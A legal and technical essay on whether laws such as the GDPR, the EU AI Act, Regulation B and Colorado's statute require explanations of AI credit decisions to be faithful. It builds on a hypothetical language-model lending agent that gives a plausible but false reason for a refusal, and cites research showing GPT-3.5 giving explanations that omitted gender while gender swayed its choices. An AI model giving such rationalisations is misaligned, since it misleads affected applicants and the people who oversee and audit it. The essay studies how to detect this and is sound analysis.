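How closely the explanation must match the causes of the decision remains open. On a strict reading, "actually applied" requires a faithful explanation, one that correctly states what produced the decision. Changing the factors it names would then change the decision in the way the explanation implies. On a lenient reading, the controller must truthfully describe its system and the data it used, but need not explain what happened inside the model.

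The judgment gives the strict reading considerable support. People must understand the reasons that "led to" the decision, and the explanation extends to the result. The suggestion about variations in the data also fits, because "a higher income would have led to approval" is either true of the system or false. The word "actually" is weaker support than it appears in English. The German text, as the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), quotes it in a circular to the financial sector, has *konkret angewandt*, which could mean "applied in the specific case" more than "applied in reality as opposed to on paper". The authority still infers a high standard. It considers that a merely general description will probably not be enough and that the information must relate to the individual case.

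A supporter of the strict reading can also rely on the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. Processing must be fair and transparent, and it is hardly fair to give a person reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal, especially if they use their one objection to argue against those reasons. Personal data must also be accurate, and this requirement may apply to the explanation itself, because a sentence such as "your income is too low for this instalment" is information about an identifiable person. This is contestable. The Court held in 2014 that the legal analysis in a residence-permit file was not personal data, although in 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data.

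Accountability is probably the most useful of the three principles, because Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. If nobody knows whether the stated reason is true, that is the controller's problem, not the applicant's. However, the Court did not rely on Article 5 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so a court would still have to accept these arguments.

The lenient reading relies on other parts of the same judgment. "Procedure" and "principles" are general words, and both can be described without knowing why a particular case was decided as it was. The Court did not want a description of every step, so it is very unlikely to have wanted an account of activations. It also left out the advocate general's verifiable causal link, even though the Vienna court had asked about it. The 2018 guidelines, which the Court cites with approval, suggest giving people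 general information about the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". An aggregate weight describes how the system treats applicants overall, and it can be correct even if that factor made no difference to a particular applicant.

A company that describes a procedure it did not apply breaches Article 15(1)(h) on either reading, and the Court told Dun & Bradstreet to account for the actual profile. Critics of the judgment therefore go a little too far if they say it gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. The Vienna court had much the same worry about controllers that provide incorrect information. But people lack a reliable way to find out that an explanation is false. CK noticed only because a very good score was so obviously incompatible with a refusal over €10 a month. If the company had sent her a mediocre score and a plausible remark about her address,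 she might never have suspected anything.

A purely lenient reading is hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation of the result. The strict reading is equally hard to defend if it means tracing the computation inside the model, because no applicant could use such an explanation. The judgment best supports a reading between these two, which requires a short and true statement of which data affected this person's result, and how. The explanation must still be faithful to how the decision depends on the data, but it need not describe the model's internal mechanism.

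One serious reason for caution is that the Court had no occasion to consider a controller that doesn't know how its system reaches decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had a scoring formula, and somebody at the company could presumably look up the weights. The Court was deciding how much of that knowledge a controller must pass on. Its remark that complexity is no excuse suggests that ignorance would not be one either, but a lender could argue that the two are different.

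### The refused loan under both readings

On the lenient reading, the lender could write to the applicant roughly as follows. A language-model agent assessed the application without human involvement. It used the application form, the bank statements and a credit file containing an ordinary repayment record and three recent changes of address. A calculator gave an average monthly income of €1,900. The lender had instructed the model to approve or refuse the loan, and had set no fixed limit for income or instalment size.

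Every sentence of this letter is true, and it lets the applicant have mistakes corrected, such as an address change that was recorded because the bureau confused the applicant with somebody else. But the letter doesn't give a reason for the refusal, so the applicant doesn't know whether to send proof of a second income, explain the moves or ask for a smaller loan.

The lender will be tempted to fill the gap with the sentence the model wrote, that the income is too low for the instalment. The lenient reading allows the lender to leave out the causes of the decision, but not to make false statements about them. Once the lender presents low income as the reason, it has made a claim about how the decision came about, and its only evidence is that the model produced the sentence. If the address changes made the difference, the letter is misleading on either reading.

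On the strict reading, the lender has to find out what affected the decision. It could run the same file repeatedly, then do the same with the address changes removed and with a higher income, and compare the refusal rates. Suppose that 73 of 100 runs end in refusal with the address changes in the file and only 20 of 100 without them. The lender would then have to mention the addresses, however reasonable the model's explanation about income sounds. If removing the address changes made no difference but raising the income did, the model's explanation would be right and the lender could send it.

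The figure of 73 also raises a difficulty for both readings. If the lender's system samples its output, chance is part of the procedure actually applied, and a complete and honest letter would have to say so. The lender can remove this source of chance by having the system always choose the most probable token, but that doesn't reveal the reason for the refusal.

Citing the lender's instructions to the model does not solve the problem either. A lender that told the model to consider only income and repayment history could truthfully report that it gave those criteria. But the model may not have followed them, and the Court's formula concerns the principles that were actually applied.

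### Enforcement

Before the judgment, the Berlin data protection commissioner had already fined a bank €300,000 over an unexplained automated rejection of a credit card application, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions in a "valid and comprehensible manner". A comprehensible reason that had no bearing on the rejection would presumably not be valid. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* dates the fine to 31 May 2023.

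Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, issued a circular dated 11 March 2025. It asked the trade association for financial services to inform its members that the authority would apply the ruling immediately and that breaches could lead to fines. It added that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if its management did not know about the specific act. A lender's directors would therefore gain little by arguing that they did not know what their agent was telling applicants.

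In September 2025 the same authority ruled on a complaint that the privacy organisation noyb brought after an energy supplier rejected a customer based on an automated credit assessment. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority found the scoring by the credit agency KSV1870 to be a prohibited automated decision. The authority restricted the processing and ordered both KSV1870 and the supplier to make comprehensive disclosures. An authority may therefore require information from the company that used a score as well as from the one that calculated it.

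The best-known fine since the judgment is the €492,000 that Hamburg's data protection commissioner imposed on a financial company over automated refusals of credit card applications. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* says the company was fined for failing to provide meaningful information about the refusals, and reports that it had answered with boilerplate. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, adds that the applicants had good credit scores and describes the refusals as incorrect. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) attributes the fine to inadequate fulfilment of the company's GDPR obligations, which fits the account of missing information better than a penalty for refusing the wrong people. Both the tracker and datenschutz notizen date the fine to 30 September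 2025, but the decision may be older, because Clyde & Co says the commissioner published an interim report on the year's fines that day.

National courts have also ruled on automated scores, though not always on the duty to explain them. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Regional Court in Bremen awarded a man €1,000 in damages after his SCHUFA score had prevented him from renting a home and obtaining insurance. The court held that an automated score is not permitted if it has a negative legal impact on the person. Because this ruling concerns whether a company may decide this way, a claimant who wins on that ground may receive compensation without learning what lowered the score.

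The Hamburg company was comparatively easy to catch because two applicants can recognise boilerplate by comparing their letters. A lender using a language model could send every applicant a different letter, with the correct income, the correct instalment and a sensible reason for the refusal. To establish a breach, the commissioner would have to ask the lender how it knows that the reason is true.

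## Explanation duties in other laws

The right to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may not apply if an attentive underwriter reviews the agent's output. Several other laws apply even when a person took part in the decision, but they differ in what the organisation must explain, and few mention accuracy.

Suppose the three changes of address caused the refusal, but the lender sends the clear, specific and false sentence its model wrote, which says the applicant's income is too low for the instalment. The table lists the rules that could apply to this refusal, or to a similar decision in another country or line of business.

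| Law | What triggers the duty | What the organisation must explain | Must it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No express rule; "clear and meaningful" |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | No express rule; "clear and comprehensible" |
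| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision about a platform worker that an automated system took or supported | The decision, with written reasons in serious cases | No express rule, but the reasons are those "leading to" the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22C | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The decision and the logic involved | Only through general principles |
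| French constitutional ruling of 2018 | A public body's decision based solely on an algorithm | How the algorithm processed this person's case, in detail | Implied |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, by any method | The specific principal reasons | Yes, in the official commentary |
| Colorado's 2026 statute | An adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced | The decision and the system's role | Not in the statute; yes in the August draft rules |

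### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using an AI system) bases on the system's output. The system must be listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, and systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes many recruitment systems, and Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

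Article 86 does not contain the word "solely". A recital describes the decision as based "mainly" on the system's output, so the article could apply when an underwriter usually follows the system's recommendation. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR largely provides that right for the refusal that no person reviewed, so Article 86 matters most when a person was involved enough to take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

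In that situation the false sentence might well remain in the explanation. Suppose the agent recommends refusal and gives low income as its reason, and the underwriter is convinced and refuses. The lender then explains that an AI system assessed the documents and recommended refusal, and that the underwriter refused because of the applicant's income. This is a true account of the underwriter's thinking, and a fair description of the "main elements of the decision" if the decision means what the underwriter did. But it doesn't mention the addresses that produced the recommendation. An applicant could reply that an explanation of the system's role has to include why it recommended refusal. The requirement that explanations be meaningful supports this reply, but the wording doesn't settle whether it is correct.

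The start date of the AI Act's right to an explanation is also hard to establish. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act and separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, while the rules for Annex III systems follow on 2 December 2027. The amending text, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

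Relying on that date is difficult because Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender can argue that no system has that status until December 2027. An applicant can answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

The other difficulty is that, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. If the lender introduced its agent in 2026 and does not change the design, it can argue that Article 86 does not bind it even in 2028. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, though this is not stated in the amendment. Systems intended for public authorities must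 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The safest conclusion is that Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but an applicant can rely on it much more confidently from 2 December 2027, and then mainly against new or redesigned systems. The postponed sections also contain the duty of deployers to tell people about their own use of high-risk systems, and the duty of providers to give deployers information that helps explain a system's output. An applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may therefore not know that the lender used an agent, and the lender may not have the information it needs to answer.

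### Credit applicants and platform workers

The Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) fits the invented loan much better. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, and the national rules that implement it apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18 gives consumers rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. An agent that only calculates income for an underwriter seems to meet that test.

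The consumer can request human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Because the directive makes the explanation part of human intervention, a lender probably has not complied if its agent writes and sends the explanation letter without a person reading it, whatever the letter contains.

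"Effects on the decision" is more demanding than the AI Act's "role", because the lender has to connect the processing to the result. A letter that attributes the refusal to income when the addresses mattered gets that connection wrong, so the false sentence would probably breach Article 18. A general letter would be more likely to comply, for example one stating that the agent assessed income, existing commitments and credit history and that its assessment led to the refusal. This would give the applicant little useful information, but it would not be false.

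Article 19 adds a narrower duty. If the lender refuses credit on the basis of a database search, it must tell the consumer the result of the search, which database it consulted and what categories of data it took into account. Whether the duty applies depends on what caused the refusal. If the lender believes its model's one-sentence explanation, it will think that the bank statements caused the refusal and may never mention the credit file, which recorded the changes of address.

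The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) protects people who work through apps, such as ride and delivery apps. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, so a platform cannot avoid the duty by saying that a human reviewed the decision, as Uber did in Amsterdam.

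The explanation may be oral. The platform must also give the worker access to a contact person with enough competence and authority to discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons leading to the decision". For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment for work done, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated reply.

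"Leading to" describes a cause, so a platform has not given the reasons leading to a courier's suspension if it cites customer complaints when the cause was an unusual pattern of locations. The requirement of a substantiated reply makes a false reason easier to discover, since the platform would have to produce the complaints. But a false reason backed by real facts could still go undetected. The courier may have received three complaints that played no part in the suspension, just as the loan applicant really does earn €1,900 a month.

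The directive also requires a human to take decisions to suspend or terminate accounts. As under the AI Act, the platform can then present the employee's reasons as the reasons for the decision. It has less room to do so here, because the facts and circumstances "leading to" a suspension would naturally include the system's output to the employee.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect in February 2026. The main change is that a controller, such as a lender, can now make significant decisions without human involvement on most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data. The stricter limits remain only for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health information.

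The test for when the safeguards apply is close to the old one. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". This puts roughly what the 2018 EU guidelines said into the statute. The controller must then give the person information about the decision, along with safeguards much like those in the EU's Article 22(3). The separate right of access still covers meaningful information about the logic involved.

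A fairly thin explanation could satisfy these words. A lender might give "information about" a decision by saying that it refused the loan by automated means and used certain documents. UK courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it does not bind them because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. An applicant who received the false sentence would probably have to rely on the general principles in Article 5, which would raise the same doubts as in the EU.

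ICO guidance points towards a higher standard. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, distinguishes six kinds of explanation, including explanations of what data was used and who is responsible for the system. Another kind, the rationale explanation, gives the reasons that led to the decision in accessible, non-technical language. The false sentence is accessible but doesn't give those reasons. However, the guidance is not binding, and the ICO marked it as under review after the 2025 Act passed.

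### The French limit on public bodies

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution, upheld a law that let public bodies take some individual decisions solely by algorithm. It did so partly because of the law's safeguards. The public body must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, the algorithm's main characteristics. If it cannot disclose those characteristics without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone.

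The Council also required the controller to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing was carried out in their case. A public body therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the controller's control and validation.

Whether this excludes language models depends on which part one emphasises. An ordinary language model does not revise its own rules while in use, because its parameters stay fixed after training unless somebody changes them. A welfare office that tested and approved one version of a model and kept it unchanged could say that it had validated the algorithm. It would have more trouble making that claim if a vendor replaced the model without notice, or if the agent stored notes from earlier cases and used them in later ones.

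But the ban on self-revising algorithms follows from the duty to explain, and a fixed model can be just as hard to explain. The office can check that its model usually reaches acceptable results and still be unable to tell a claimant how the model processed her file. On the Council's reasoning, that check should not be enough, even though the ban doesn't cover the model. A plausible but false reason would plainly fail, because it doesn't describe how the model processed the file. The ruling doesn't help the loan applicant, because it concerns public bodies and the lender is a private company.

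### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refusal triggers this duty whether it came from a formula, a loan officer or a language model.

Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for its decision, or tell the applicant that they can request them. It is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses credit scoring, it may not leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant will not see why it is relevant.

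The commentary also describes how to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 30 points for income and 25 for residential stability, and the applicant gets 20 and 5. The shortfall is 10 points for income and 20 for stability, so stability ranks first as a reason. A language model doesn't assign such points, so the lender would need another way to compare the two factors.

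A lender might rely on a different part of the commentary, but the argument would be weak. Regulation B calls any method other than a statistically sound scoring system a "judgmental system", which on its face would include the invented agent. For those systems, the reasons must relate to the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. The lender could argue that income qualifies because the agent was given the income figure. But the reason must also be a principal one, and a factor that the agent merely read is not necessarily a principal reason for the refusal. The false sentence breaches Regulation B more clearly than it breaches the other laws compared here.

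The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own method is no defence. It added that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form if it did not reflect the real one.

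The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal probably makes federal enforcement against opaque models less likely, but the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary remained in place, and applicants can sue lenders themselves. The circulars had mostly explained what the duty to give accurate reasons already required, so a lender that does not know why its model refused somebody still cannot be confident of complying.

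### Colorado's new statute

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes the duty when an automated system "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about credit, employment, housing or insurance, and the outcome is adverse. The system's output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking, scoring or recommending, so the duty can apply even when an underwriter is involved. The statute exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, provided they do not produce a recommendation or other inference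 that materially influences the decision. TD's memo-writing mortgage agent would be close to the limit of this exemption if the bank used it in Colorado.

Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request further details, including the system's name and the types and sources of personal data used. The statute does not expressly require reasons or an accurate description. A deployer could satisfy the wording by reporting that an automated system assessed the application and recommended refusal. This part of the statute also does not clearly forbid volunteering a false reason, though doing so might violate ordinary consumer protection law.

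The attorney general must adopt rules to fill in the details. The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was much stricter than the statute. A deployer would have to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason rested on an inference, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. For example, if an employer's agent inferred from three changes of address that an applicant was unreliable and marked the applicant down, the employer would have to disclose both the inference and the addresses.

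The draft also covered organisations that do not understand their own systems. A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision "does not comply" with the statute. This is very close to the CFPB's withdrawn position on complex algorithms, but it would apply well beyond credit. The draft's example of a sufficiently specific reason is the applicant's credit score and length of employment. The false sentence about income is at least as specific, so a separate accuracy rule is useful.

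It is uncertain how much of this will survive. The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October 2026, and the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that it changed the required contents of the disclosures. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) adds that the revised draft is not final and gives 26 October as the date of the public hearing. A company could also object that the attorney general may only "clarify and implement" the statute, not add a new duty to give reasons. The legislature's stated aim that consumers receive "meaningful and understandable information" is a reasonable answer.

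Applicants refused a loan in Colorado would probably still receive the reasons in a notice required by federal law. Under the August draft, a lender may send a federal credit notice instead of the state's own explanation of the decision, if it does so within 30 days and adds the state-specific information about the system and the consumer's rights. The state's accuracy rule would matter more to job applicants and tenants, at least where no federal notice applies. They could not sue under the statute, because only the attorney general enforces it. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, so a company that sent a false reason would usually have a chance to replace it with the true one, if the company can determine the true reason.

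## Faithful explanations, plausible explanations and justifications

In its letter, the lender gives low income as the reason for refusing the €10,000 loan. The applicant can judge whether this sounds convincing, and a credit expert can judge whether it is a good ground for refusing a loan of that size. Neither can tell from the letter whether income affected this decision.

### Convincing reasons and actual causes

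In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on it, believing that it describes the model, whereas a less convincing explanation might have made the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

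Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need an explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting wrong answers, although the highlights would not show how the model reached any of its answers. Similarly, if applicants tell a lender in a survey that its letters are clear and helpful, the lender has measured the letters' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

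Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether plausibility and faithfulness were correlated in explanations of three language models. They measured plausibility by how closely the words an explanation method highlighted matched the words people had marked as the reason for an answer, and faithfulness by how well the highlighted words scored on a faithfulness test. They detected no correlation, though with about 400 examples per model they could have missed a weak one.

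A justification consists of reasons that would make a decision right or lawful, whether or not they produced it. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) draws on philosophy to distinguish justifications from explanations. A justification consists of normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, while an explanation gives the decision-maker's motives or the facts that brought the decision about. A language model's refusal has causes whether or not the model has motives, so that question can be left open.

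Suppose the applicant pays €1,100 in rent and supports two children on €1,900 a month. The lender could then justify the refusal by showing that the applicant cannot afford another €320. If the three changes of address caused the refusal, this justification is still sound, but the letter is wrong about how the decision was made. Conversely, "The agent refused you because you moved three times" could be a faithful explanation but a very poor justification, and the applicant would then need that explanation to contest the decision.

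A rationalisation is an explanation, given after a decision, that offers plausible reasons other than the ones that led to it. It doesn't require an intent to deceive. An explanation given after the decision can also be entirely faithful. The model's sentence about income is a rationalisation if the address changes caused the refusal, but faithful if income did.

### Changing the file and running the agent again

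One can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a factor it names and seeing whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an early version called erasure, in which researchers delete the words an explanation ranks as most important and expect the output to change. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two measures that grew out of erasure. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the named words are deleted, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when only those words remain.

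An explanation of a decision about a person can be defined as faithful to the extent that changing the factors it names would change the decision in the way it implies, and no factor it omits has a large effect. Without the second condition, a lender could pick any factor with a small but real influence and present it as the reason.

The effect of a factor is a difference between two probabilities:

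$$\text{effect} = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{original file}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{changed file})$$

The lender can estimate both with the repeated runs that the strict reading of the GDPR requires. Suppose it runs the model 100 times on each of three versions of the applicant's file and gets the following results, which replace the earlier invented ones.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs | Effect in points | Standard error |
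|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | – | – |
| Income raised by a fifth, to €2,280 | 88 | 2 | about 4 |
| Address changes removed | 35 | 55 | about 6 |

The standard error indicates how much an estimated effect would typically vary if the lender repeated the whole exercise. For two refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ runs, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With rates of 0.90 and 0.88, the standard error is 0.044, or about 4 points. A common way to show the uncertainty is a range of roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. For income, the range runs from 7 points in the wrong direction to 11 in the right one, so the results are compatible with no effect. For the addresses, it runs from 44 to 66 points. The sentence about income thus fails both conditions, because income makes no detectable difference and the sentence omits the address,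 which makes a very large difference.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a real example of this pattern. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the woman in 74% of the runs. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

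Matton and colleagues also turn the comparison into a score. For each factor, they measure how much the distribution of answers shifts when the factor changes, and how often the model's explanations cite it as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements across all the factors. If the loan agent always cites income and never the addresses, the correlation is −1, the worst possible value. With only two factors, though, a correlation is almost always 1 or −1, so this result is less conclusive than it sounds. Matton and colleagues deal with small numbers of factors by pooling information from many questions.

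### What the test can miss

The lender raised the income by a fifth, but an applicant on €3,500 might have got the loan despite the addresses, which would make "Your income is too low" partly true. The lender should try several incomes before calling the sentence false. If refusals fall sharply above a certain income, the letter should mention both income and addresses.

One factor can also hide the effect of another. After the lender removes the address changes, 35 refusals remain, and income may be responsible for many of them. Suppose that removing the address changes and raising the income leaves 5 refusals. Income then has an effect of 30 points that did not show up while the address changes were in the file. In the extreme case, the agent has two reasons that are each enough for refusal, and removing either one alone changes nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumptions behind this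 kind of test. One of them, which they do not endorse, is that factors contribute independently.

The result also depends on how the lender edits the file. It could leave the address history blank, or replace the three moves with eight years at one address. A blank history may look like a missing document, and the agent might refuse for that reason. Basu and Chakraborty measured the effect of such choices by keeping the words that an explanation highlighted and either deleting all the others or replacing them with words from other texts. They counted how often the highlighted words preserved the model's prediction better than an equal number of random words. For one model judging how two sentences relate logically, the figure was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. The same explanations therefore looked faithful when the other words were deleted, but worse than chance when they were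 replaced.

The random words are an important control because removing almost any text affects a language model's output. Without a control, a test tends to make the explanation look more faithful than it is. Across 120 set-ups, Basu and Chakraborty's method and the standard comprehensiveness test disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those cases the standard test rated the explanation more favourably. The lender could add a similar control by removing three unimportant entries from the credit file and checking that the refusal rate stays near 90%.

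Some edits make the file contradict itself. If the lender deletes the moves from the credit file, the bank statements may still show rent going to three different landlords. If it raises the salary payments but not the income on the application form, the agent may treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud, which could cancel out the benefit of the higher income. Matton and colleagues assume that one can change each factor without affecting the others. This is easier to do in a short question about two nurses than in a loan file.

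Agents are more complicated to explain because their early steps affect their later ones. If the statements showed a higher income, the agent might never request the credit file. The lender has to rerun every step to measure the full effect of income, but hold the earlier steps fixed to measure how the income figure affected the final model call. These are different quantities, though both could reasonably be called "the effect of income".

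Finally, the lender can only test factors that somebody thinks of. It might test the addresses and the income but not the applicant's surname or the order of the documents. Even if every test succeeds, a factor that nobody tested could have had a large effect.

For these reasons, it makes little sense to call an explanation faithful without further detail. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes and a stated margin of error, and requires the changes to be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. An organisation can still show that an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

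### One refusal among many possible runs

The lender needs repeated runs because a single rerun can mislead it. With the invented figures, a run with the higher income would end in approval 12% of the time, and the lender might then conclude that income was the reason after all. A run without the address changes would still end in refusal 35% of the time, and the lender might conclude that the addresses didn't matter.

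If the lender's system always picks the most probable token, repeating a run with the same input gives no new information, but trivial differences in the input can change the decision in a close case. The lender should therefore vary details that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order of the documents or the wording of the form, and measure the refusal rate across those variants.

It is not obvious how a difference in refusal rates explains the single refusal the applicant received. If each run used its own set of random numbers, and the lender could replay the same 100 sets on both versions of the file, 90 sets would lead to refusal with the address changes and 35 without them. At least 55 of the 90 refusals would then depend on the address changes, because at most 35 could also occur without them. At most 65 would, because only 65 sets lead to approval without the changes. Leaving sampling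 error aside, the probability that this applicant's refusal depended on the address changes is therefore between 55/90 and 65/90, or 61% and 72%.

The lender can truthfully write that the address changes greatly raised the chance of refusal and probably caused this one, but not that they certainly did. Running the agent another thousand times would give more precise estimates of the two refusal rates, but it would not remove this uncertainty, because the applicant's own refusal would still be one draw from the distribution.

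### The level at which an explanation must be true

All of this concerns how the decision depends on the file, not what happened inside the model, so some researchers would say it doesn't test faithfulness at all. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which tests whether models can predict their own answers when some of their input is missing, calls the quality it measures "behavioral faithfulness". It notes Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that tests of this kind only establish that a model is consistent with itself. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out, nobody can practically observe the true explanation and compare it with the one given.

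An explanation can be meant to be true at different levels, the lowest being the model's parameters and activations. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that only the full model with all its weights describes the complete mechanism, which is no use to the applicant.

Internal features, one level up, are patterns in the activations that researchers can associate with a concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". In another test by intervention, this time inside the model, the researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, and the model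 answered "Sacramento".

Without such a test, a readable description of an internal state can be misleading. Šekrst and Geld examine a method that turns activations into English sentences and counts a sentence as successful if a second model can reconstruct the activations from it. They object that a sentence can identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does. For instance, "applicant with an unstable home life" might reliably pick out a state that occurs when the model processes files like this one but plays no part in the refusal.

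The highest level consists of factors a person recognises, such as income and addresses. This is the right level for the applicant, and it matches the middle reading of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which the lender must truthfully state which data affected the result and how. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues similarly argue that a rejected loan applicant needs a very different explanation from a data scientist debugging the model.

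Staying at this level can leave the reason for a refusal unclear. One agent might treat frequent moves as a sign of unreliability, and another as a sign of identity fraud. Both could refuse 90 times with the address changes and 35 times without them, so the test would not distinguish between them. Yet an applicant refused by the first agent should send an employer's reference, while one refused by the second should send a copy of a passport. The lender can partly address this by testing further changes at the same level, such as adding proof of identity to the file and seeing whether refusals fall.

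An explanation can also be true but incomplete. "Your three recent changes of address greatly increased the chance of refusal" leaves out the 35 refusals that would have happened anyway, the calculator and the model's several billion parameters, but it is true and the applicant can act on it. Post-hoc explanations (those produced after the decision) are always incomplete to some degree.

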